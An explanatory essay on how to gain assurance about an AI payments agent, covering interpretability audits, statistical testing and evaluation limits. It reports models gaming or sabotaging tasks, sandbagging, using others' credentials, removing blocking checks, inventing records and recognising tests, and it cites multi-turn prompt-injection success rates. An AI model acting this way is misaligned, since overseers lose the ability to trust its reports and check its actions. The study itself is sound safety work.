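Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. The two numbers average 5 and 2 on invoices whose footer claims that the head of accounts has approved the payment, and 1 and 2 on all other invoices.

A probe is a simple formula that engineers fit to labelled examples to predict a property from the activations. Here it could predict that an invoice's footer contains a claim of approval whenever the first number exceeds 3. If it is right about 98 of 100 new invoices, the engineers can conclude that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it when deciding to pay. The probe also detects only the property they labelled.

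Learned features do not require labels. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that engineers train to rewrite each list of activations as the sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. A person or another language model looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "claims of authority". This can reveal something nobody thought to look for. However, the name is a guess based on examples, and the features never add up exactly to the original activations, so the remainder may contain what the engineers want to find.

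In an intervention, engineers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Suppose they add the difference between the two averages above, which is 4 and 0, while the model reads ordinary invoices. If the model then pays invoices it would otherwise refuse, they have evidence of a cause, which neither a probe nor a feature provides. But the change may also have unintended effects. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), models pushed towards honesty in this way often confessed to faults they did not have.

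Like ordinary testing, all three methods are limited to inputs that somebody has run, because activations exist only for those inputs. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the model pays any invoice containing the phrase "ref. Aurora-7". If the engineers record activations on 50 ordinary invoices, none of which contains the phrase, the hidden rule may leave no trace in the recordings.

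Nor can these methods find a fault that lies outside the model, as the cause of the double payments does.

### The doubt left after a clean result

A clean result should be more reassuring when inspectors have greater detection power, meaning a better chance of catching a real fault. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 models like the supplier's have a hidden fault, and that inspectors find the fault nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. They would catch 90 of the faulty models and pass the other 10 along with the 900 sound ones, so about 1.1 per cent of the 910 models that pass would be faulty.

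More generally, let p be the probability of a fault before the inspection and d the detection power. The inspectors pass a faulty model with probability p(1 − d) and a sound one with probability 1 − p, so the probability that a model which passed is faulty is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table gives the result for three values of each.

| Detection power | Doubt left if it was 1% before | Doubt left if it was 10% before | Doubt left if it was 50% before |
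|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 47.4% |

A very good inspection of a model that people strongly suspect leaves as much doubt, 9.1 per cent, as a nearly worthless inspection of a model that they mostly trusted already. A supplier that reports low risk after a clean inspection may therefore be relying almost entirely on what it believed beforehand, so the finance director should ask what that belief was and how good the inspection was.

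Power depends on both where the inspectors look and how well they look. If they check 80 per cent of the places where a fault could be, and would recognise it in 90 per cent of those, their power is 72 per cent. Anthropic's coverage was incomplete when it searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. An AI agent that helped to select the transcripts had overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set. Written transcripts are much easier to search than a model's activations.

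False alarms further weaken the evidence that a pass provides. If inspectors flag half of the faulty models and half of the sound ones, a pass doesn't change the probability of a fault.

### Searching for planted faults

Nobody can measure how often inspection finds real hidden faults, because nobody knows which models have them. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and test whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored it, and to hide that it was doing so. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective. The result is promising, but it is weak evidence about other faults, because all four teams searched the same model for the same fault.

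To cover a wider range of cases, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models using 14 different faults. One fault made the model flatter its users, another made it favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third made it fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each fault in some models with sample conversations and in others with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, some with one method and the rest with another that worked better.

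An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 played the auditor. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if another language model judged that at least one was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text rather than as conversation. The suspect model's training not to confess seemed to have less effect in that format.

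The tools that read or altered activations did less well. On the easiest group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on models with the stronger training against confession they lowered it by three to four points. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above that of chat, and the average success rate was 22.2 per cent.

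Part of the trouble was that the auditing agent did not always follow up the clues it was given. One sparse autoencoder picked up a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue to the faked solutions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. It did follow the clue in another case, involving models that criticised proposed laws on AI. On one of these models, the agent detected the criticism in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with a tool that simply forced the model to begin its answers in various ways.

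These figures may understate what inspecting internals can do, because a skilled person might have made better use of the clues than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But the test was lenient in other respects. The auditor had ten guesses, and every model had a fault, so false alarms were not penalised. Sheshadri and colleagues add that faults which researchers plant with narrow training may be easier to find than faults that arise more diffusely. Taking the figures at face value, if an inspection with a 58 per cent success rate found no fault, it would reduce a 10 per cent probability of a fault to about 4.5 per cent. With a success rate of 22.2 per cent, the probability would fall only to about 8 per cent.

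### When some of the models are sound

A real inspector doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that recreated this uncertainty, run at the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. To mislead the inspectors, the team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

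A second team of three or four people spent 160 hours on the five models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes designed in earlier work to detect deception. They flagged all three sound models and one of the two sandbaggers and cleared the other sandbagger, so they classified one of the five models correctly.

The probes worked better than reading transcripts or prompting the models. The first team had defeated those methods by training its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. One probe correctly indicated deception in a sandbagger across many tests. But the probes also reacted to the odd habits of models that weren't sandbagging. The inspectors got contradictory results and didn't know which to believe.

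In a second phase, the inspectors could retrain the models. After training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question, both sandbaggers performed at full strength. The inspectors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. Removing the fault was therefore easier than identifying which models had it. Taylor and colleagues warn that faults that depend on a password may be unusually easy to remove. They also say they can't estimate a detection rate from ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of inspectors.

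### How many finds would be enough

If inspectors find ten planted faults out of ten, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that their detection power, the chance that they find a fault that is present, exceeds about 74 per cent. Inspectors with a power of 74 per cent would find all ten about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that power, a clean result would reduce a 10 per cent probability that a model has a fault to 2.8 per cent.

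Even if the four teams count as independent trials on different faults, three successes out of four are consistent with a method that detects as few as 25 per cent of faults.

Suppose the supplier wants to reduce a 10 per cent doubt to 1 per cent. It needs a detection power of about 91 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, its inspectors would have to find 32 planted faults out of 32. If they missed one, they would have to find 50 out of 51.

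These calculations assume that the planted faults resemble any real ones. Nobody knows what the real faults would be like, and researchers plant only faults that they can think of and know how to create. The calculated uncertainty is therefore the least that anyone could reasonably claim.

### The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used heavily itself and released to selected customers. The update assesses whether the model might act against Anthropic's wishes in ways that made later catastrophes more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research. In April, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

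The auditors found that the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, but they found no sign of a hidden goal. Anthropic considers three explanations: the model may have no dangerous tendencies beyond those already known, it may have others that it hid from the auditors, or it may have others that didn't appear often or clearly enough during the audit for anyone to notice. The first explanation corresponds to 1 − p in the formula, and the other two together correspond to p(1 − d). Anthropic has "moderate confidence" that the first is much more likely, but it doesn't give a number for either p or d.

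The case against deliberate hiding is that the model is poor at keeping secrets. When testers told it never to reveal a password, it could not reliably keep the password secret over a long conversation. In another test, it had to carry out a secret side task while writing long chains of thought. It went undetected only about 3.8 per cent of the time, though earlier models almost never went undetected. Anthropic notes that this evidence is limited because the testers put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a goal acquired in training. Anthropic also can't rule out that the model underperformed on purpose.

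The third explanation is harder to exclude, as Anthropic's tests with planted faults show. Human investigators found a fault that researchers had worked hard to disguise in one model. An automated audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had written into a model's instructions. It also rated all four models from another experiment as worse than comparison models, although a quick manual review found some worrying behaviour in the comparison models too. A person working with an automated auditor picked out all three sabotaging models from a group of five, but nobody had trained those three to conceal the sabotage.

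In the latest exercise, the model inserted errors into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and the auditors missed this behavior.

These results add up to 15 finds out of 19, but the total means little because most of the cases were fairly easy. Researchers made only two of them hard on purpose, by disguising the fault in one and choosing a behaviour that audits struggle to detect in the other. The auditors found one of those two.

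Anthropic replies that it never claimed its audit would catch behaviour absent from both the audit and the company's ordinary use of the model, and that its monitoring during use does detect the inserted errors. This is a reasonable defence of its layered argument, but it narrows what a clean audit can show. The assurance covers the ways Anthropic's staff used the model that spring, and might not extend to a new tool with a shared memory file.

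Inspecting the model's internals played a small part in the case. Some models recognise tests and behave better in them, so the researchers suppressed the activations that represent being in a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that this method would expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks the situation is real. It did not use the method in its most realistic tests. Anthropic was also reassured by what it calls a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models.

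In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August report also covered a newer, unreleased model, so the change doesn't show that the April estimate was wrong.

### Interpretability as proof

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for developing something like a medical scan for models, which could reveal a tendency to lie or to seek power. His target was for it to reliably detect most problems by 2027. The same year, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that nobody should expect this degree of reliability. He still thinks interpretability research is worth doing as one layer of defence among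 several.

Nanda and Amodei disagree largely about how high detection power can get, and on the results so far Nanda is right about the present. The inspectors in Taylor and colleagues' exercise had access to activations and still cleared a sandbagging model. In AuditBench, tools for inspecting a model's internals did worse than tools that anyone could use from outside. These results don't refute Amodei, who was describing a goal, but a supplier can't cite a goal as evidence.

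The best argument for Amodei's view is that a model can be trained to look harmless from outside. When the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model, reading their answers was of little use, but the probes detected something that didn't show in the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after a round of training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. Inspection may therefore be more useful for comparing a model with an earlier version than for judging it on its own.

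Nanda's layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose one team tests behaviour and another inspects activations, and each has a 50 per cent chance of catching a fault if there is one. If their misses are independent, both teams miss a fault a quarter of the time, and two clean results reduce the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If both teams use the same 50 invoices and therefore miss the same faults, the second clean result adds nothing, and the probability stays at 5.3 per cent, where the first result left it. A team that inspects activations should therefore choose its own inputs.

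As with written explanations, a result that points to a problem is easier to use than one that finds nothing. If a feature labeled "claims of authority" activates whenever the agent pays an unmatched invoice, an employee can test that lead on other invoices without trusting the label.

When the supplier says its researchers looked inside the model and found no hidden faults, the finance director can ask how many planted faults the same people found with the same tools, who chose those faults, and how many sound models they flagged by mistake. If the supplier has never run such a test, she can't estimate how likely its researchers were to find a real fault, and she should remain about as doubtful as she was before.

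She can also rely less on the answer by using a separate program that releases money only when the warehouse has issued a delivery note. This would stop a payment for goods that never arrived, even if no one found the rule about "ref. Aurora-7" inside the model.

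## How much testing a claim needs

The finance director's second subclaim is that the agent pays fewer than 1 invoice in 10,000 without authority. Studying the design or the model's activations may suggest how the agent goes wrong, but not how often. To measure the rate, somebody has to run invoices through the agent and count how many it would pay without authority. She can do this without risking money by having the agent decide what it would do with each day's real invoices while her clerks keep making the payments. How many invoices would she need to test?

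### The rule of three

If the agent pays wrongly at a rate p, it gets one invoice right with probability 1 − p. It gets N invoices right in a row with probability (1 − p)^N, provided that what happens with one invoice has no bearing on the next. To rule out a rate of p or worse with 95 per cent confidence, the finance director needs a clean run so long that an agent with that rate would manage it at most 5 per cent of the time:

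(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05

When p is small, the left side is very close to e^(−pN). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pN has to be about 3, so she needs about 3/p invoices without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 30,000 invoices, or 30 working days. By the same rule, the 2,000 clean invoices in Marta Weiss's test show only that fewer than about 1 payment in 670 fails to match its order.

If the agent makes a mistake during the test, she needs a longer run to support the same claim.

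| Wrong payments in the test | Invoices needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

Her three months contain about 60 working days, which is enough time for a test that allows one wrong payment but not two. She should choose the length of the test in advance. If she plans to stop at 30,000 invoices after a clean run, but to continue to 47,400 after a single failure, the agent gets two chances to pass. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 invoices would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. If an engineer fixes the fault that caused the failure, the agent is a new version and the count restarts at zero.

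A test like this rejects a bad agent quickly. At two double payments per thousand invoices, the first would turn up after about 500 invoices on average. But the test also rejects many good agents. An agent that errs once in 100,000 invoices, ten times better than she needs, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 invoices.

Someone also has to check whether each payment was right, which takes 2,500 hours for 30,000 invoices at five minutes each. A program can compare most payments with the delivery and payment records, but if it catches only 80 per cent of wrong payments, supporting the same claim takes 37,500 invoices with no errors found.

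Her promise of fewer than six unauthorised payments in a quarter with 60,000 invoices is also stricter than a long-run rate of 1 in 10,000. An agent with exactly that rate would break the promise in 55 per cent of quarters by chance alone. To have a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the agent needs a rate of about 1 in 23,000, and showing that takes about 69,000 clean invoices. She would do better to claim a long-run rate, or to allow for bad luck in the quarterly figure.

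### When the invoices resemble one another

The rule of three treats every invoice as a separate trial. In practice a supplier may send ten invoices with the same layout, and an agent that misreads one of them will probably misread others. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the invoices in a batch fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 and rare failures, once one invoice in a batch of ten goes wrong, each of the other nine has about a 10 per cent chance of going wrong too. Each failure therefore brings 0.9 others with it on average, and the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1.9:

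30,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 15,800

A clean run of 30,000 invoices then provides as much evidence as about 15,800 independent ones, so it rules out rates above 1 in 5,300 instead of 1 in 10,000. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, she would need 57,000 invoices, nearly everything that arrives in her three months. If the correlation were 1, the 30,000 invoices would count as only 3,000 trials, one per batch.

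The correction is approximate, and it depends on how correlated failures are, which she may not know. A test without failures can't show whether failures come in bunches, so she has to estimate the correlation from past mistakes, for example by checking whether last year's double payments came from a few suppliers or many. She can also avoid much of the problem by spreading the test over more suppliers and more weeks.

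### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. For their target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without one. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with a thousand copies. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued on these grounds that testing cannot establish such reliability for software. They also did not think engineers could avoid the problem by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs, and demonstrating that would take an equally infeasible amount of testing.

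Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year by asking what a clean record predicts. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a t/(t + m) chance of running another m hours without failing, which is one half when m equals t. Rushby applies this to aircraft in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*. All the aircraft of one type might fly a billion hours in total, while engineers can test for perhaps 100,000. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 is about 50 per cent, and the chance of a billion is about 1 in 10,000. The finance director's clean 30 days, taken alone, would give her only even odds that the next 30 will be clean.

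### Miles driven

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the same calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12 and a half years.

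Ten years later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has almost covered that distance. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Distance alone doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires a record free of deaths. At the national death rate they used, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

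Injuries are much more common, so people can compare them sooner. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo gives a reduction of 95 per cent, which Clubic puts at 55 fewer crashes. Those figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo's cars, against about 58 for human drivers. Three is a small number, but by the arithmetic behind the table above, the true average could be as high as 7.75 at 95 per cent confidence, which would still be a reduction of 87 per cent.

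The main worry is therefore the figure of 58 for human drivers, rather than chance. It is an estimate, because nobody observed human drivers covering those miles. Waymo bases its human figures on police reports and mileage in the areas it serves. People don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report its own to the federal regulator. To allow for this, the company applies a 32 per cent correction to the human injury figures. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

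Other problems are harder to quantify. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that snow rarely falls where Waymo drives and that the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo (2025) records that federal reporting rules changed in June 2025, partway through the series. Nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, and an empty car has no occupants who could be injured. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. That seems a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new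 car. It matters less to pedestrians, because their risk depends on the cars and drivers actually on the road.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million of Waymo's miles. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, close to the company's own figure. However, the miles date from 2021 to 2024, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

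These miles support claims only about city streets, because Waymo compares itself with human drivers only on surface streets. In November 2026 California barred the company's cars from freeways. The state's motor vehicle department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" there because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The ban doesn't contradict the street figures, because it applies to a different kind of road.

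### Starting with some confidence in the design

Waymo calls its crash data a "retrospective validation" and says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. A company that relied on miles alone would have to put cars on the road before it had shown they were safe. Engineers therefore need to start with some confidence from the design and then add to it through testing.

That confidence is hard to express in numbers. Reviewers who have studied a design may be able to say they are 90 per cent sure it is good, but they can hardly say how likely each possible failure rate is. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which reviewers state only the beliefs they can defend and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

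For the payments agent, reviewers might be 90 per cent sure that it errs at most once in 100,000 invoices. The finance director then assumes that, if they are right, it errs exactly that often. If they are wrong, she assumes it errs once in 10,000, since that is the unacceptable rate hardest to notice in a test. An agent of the first kind gets through 8,300 invoices without an error 92 per cent of the time, and one of the second kind 44 per cent of the time. After a clean run of that length, her confidence that the agent meets her claim is

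(0.9 × 0.92) / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 0.95

So she needs about 8,300 clean invoices instead of 30,000. The saving depends heavily on the confidence she starts with.

| Confidence from the design | Clean invoices needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The method takes the reviewers' 90 per cent as given and is conservative only about what they leave unspecified. If the evidence really justified 50 per cent, then 8,300 clean invoices would make her 68 per cent confident, not 95. The reviewers must also base their figure on something other than the test, otherwise she counts the same evidence twice. The method still assumes independent invoices, a constant failure rate and a test that resembles the agent's real work.

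Rushby explains how this works for aircraft. Reviewers who have scrutinised the software closely may be 90 per cent confident that it has no faults. But if regulators approve ten aircraft types on that basis, they should expect one to have faults, so they also need some evidence that a faulty type would still fly safely. Even under the worst assumption about how often a faulty type fails, a period of flying without failure gives useful support for a total of about ten times as many hours. Supporting a billion hours therefore takes 100 million, but these don't all have to be flown before the type enters service. A new type begins with only a few aircraft, so flight tests can cover the first six months, and those months then help to justify the next six. The finance director could copy this by letting the agent pay a small group of suppliers first and adding more as its record without failures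 grows.

She will find it harder to match the 90 per cent confidence. Rushby notes that this confidence comes from requirements, a visible design and development records, which machine learning does not provide.

She can have grounds for confidence in an ordinary program that checks the agent's work. Rushby describes a result that he and Littlewood obtained for a system paired with a checking program: the chance of a failure is at most the main system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the checking program is faulty. If the agent would pay twice for 2 invoices in every 1,000, and reviewers are 95 per cent sure that the program which blocks second payments has no faults, the chance of a double payment is at most 0.002 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. This figure averages a 95 per cent chance of no double payments and a 5 per cent chance that they continue at up to 2 in 1,000. A run of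 about 1,500 invoices with no double payments, a day and a half's work, would rule out a rate as high as 2 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

### Tests that measure something else

Every calculation so far assumes that the test resembles the agent's real work and measures the right thing. Testing on more invoices doesn't help if either assumption is false. An agent that refused every invoice would make no unauthorised payments in a test of 30,000, but it would also never pay a supplier.

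Developers of language models make this mistake when they measure safety by how often a model refuses requests. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* argued that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" ("eval" is the industry's word for such a test). A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail a person who needs help, as Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also warns them about test questions that appear in the training data, models that find shortcuts to passing, and the use of language models as judges. A judge may mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains the harmful information. The advice carries some weight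 because Anthropic runs such tests and has had trouble with them, but it is guidance and doesn't measure how often tests mislead.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether scores on HarmBench, a test developers use to see whether models refuse harmful requests, reflect a single trait. If they did, one underlying scale should largely explain which models pass which questions. It didn't for the models in the study, so two models with the same score may be weak in different places. Similarly, two payments agents could each handle 98 per cent of test invoices correctly, with one making mistakes on blurred scans and the other paying forgeries. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking of any such result what the testers measured and which claim that supports.

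### Failures too rare to meet

A test on 30,000 invoices has only an 11 per cent chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 250,000 invoices, or about once a year. The finance director can accept this risk if the fault is a wrong payment of 4,000 euros, but not if it is a leak of every supplier's bank details. A failure rate does not reflect this difference in harm.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that some serious failures may be too rare to show up in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for them. These agents change a model's tasks and surroundings and adapt to its responses. They have found models doing things that would be alarming in an agent that handles money, such as using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

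A search of this kind finds failures much faster than random sampling, but it can't show how common they are in ordinary work, because the auditors pick situations in which they expect trouble. If one attempt in 50 produces a failure, that doesn't mean 2 per cent of ordinary tasks go wrong. The finance director also can't add 5,000 searches that found nothing to her clean invoices and apply the rule of three to the total. She should use the searches to decide which limits to add, and the random sample to estimate the agent's error rate in ordinary work.

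### People who choose the inputs

An AI agent has no fixed failure rate against fraud, because the fraudster chooses what it reads. If 1 forged invoice in 10,000 gets through, a fraudster who sends 1,000 slightly different forgeries has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, and he can then send more of the same kind. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) doubted in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* that trial driving alone could show a vehicle to be safe.

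Attackers also learn from each reply, which a test made of single prompts leaves out. Cisco's researchers attacked 15 models both with single prompts and with whole conversations, in which they could rephrase a refused request or build up to it slowly. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

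| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The conversations averaged about five prompts. If each prompt had an independent 2.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 13 per cent of the time, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.4. A buyer can't just multiply the single-prompt figure to estimate the one for conversations, because the order of the models changes and Nova Micro did better in conversation. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its figure for conversations from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the researchers found no model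 card or public benchmark that mentions such an effect.

Cisco sells protection against these attacks, and developers have since released newer models. But researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, found something similar with agents that use tools. They split 176 harmful tasks into innocent-looking steps. Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that some models completed about twice as many tasks this way as in single-prompt tests.

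Anthropic's November recommendations deal with the same gap. "Humans extract harmful information from a model through gradual escalation," the company wrote, as quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In one of its examples, a user seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, but is actually preparing a romance scam, which becomes clear only over several messages and not from any single question. Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its answers in the conversation is inappropriate.

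The payments agent can have conversations too, because it e-mails suppliers. The finance director could ask a colleague to play a supplier who queries a delivery, then mentions a change of bank, and a week later asks for payment to the new account. She should count the whole exchange as one trial. Testing the agent on thirty thousand separate invoices would give her almost no evidence of how it handles such an exchange.

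### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model by now, and OpenAI expects each generation to recognise test environments that the previous one did not.

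Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In a recent OpenAI study, the models that most often reasoned about what they were being tested for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models behave better when they think they are being watched. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its rates didn't match those in real use. OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

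Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how models behave outside the test settings. But he also sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Selsam's concern is compatible with that evidence, since a model with no long-term goal may still behave differently when a task looks artificial. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes measures Anthropic has added to make its automated audits more realistic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation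 that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

If the agent recognised 80 per cent of the finance director's 30,000 invoices as a test and took special care with them, only the other 6,000 would provide evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and they would rule out only rates worse than 1 in 2,000. If it recognised all of them, she would have no such evidence.

Using each day's real invoices removes the most obvious clues that the agent is being tested, but not all of them. OpenAI sometimes has a model continue real past conversations while another model imitates the tools, and warns that inconsistencies in the imitation can reveal the test. No money moves in the finance director's trial, so something has to stand in for the bank. If that stand-in confirms every transfer within a second, at any hour, the agent may be able to tell that it's in a test.

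She can look for such an effect without waiting for rare failures by comparing how often the agent does something routine during the trial and afterwards. If it refers 50 invoices in 1,000 to a person during the trial but 20 in 1,000 once the money is real, one day's work is enough to show that the difference is unlikely to be chance. The invoices may have changed, or the agent may be less careful than it was in the trial. Until she knows which, she shouldn't rely on the 30,000 clean invoices.

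## Showing that limits, monitoring and human intervention work in use

Suppose the agent passes its trial and starts paying real money on 1 April. Three of the finance director's four subclaims are about safeguards around the agent: something outside it enforces its limits, people notice a departure within an hour, and a named person can stop it and reverse its payments. When her visitor returns in July, he wants to know whether these safeguards worked from April to June.

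### Design and operation

Auditors assess separately whether a safeguard is well designed and whether it operates effectively. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's internal controls over its accounts, a safeguard is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the person running it has that competence and authority. A rule that the employee on night duty must answer every alert within an hour may be well designed. But if the alerts went to the phone of someone who left in May, the safeguard did not operate in June, and reading the rule would not reveal the failure.

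To test the design, an auditor can follow one invoice from arrival to payment and ask at each step what could go wrong and what would catch it. The auditor would notice that nothing stops a second payment for the same delivery. To test whether the controls worked in use, the auditor needs evidence from the whole quarter. The PCAOB ranks the usual methods from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, reading the records, and repeating the check.

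The same distinction matters when the finance director relies on a supplier. PCAOB's *AS 2601* describes two kinds of report on a service company's safeguards. One covers whether the safeguards were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. The other also covers whether the tested safeguards worked throughout a period. A report of the first kind dated 31 March gives her no evidence of how the supplier's safeguards worked during the quarter.

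### Fifty-nine approvals

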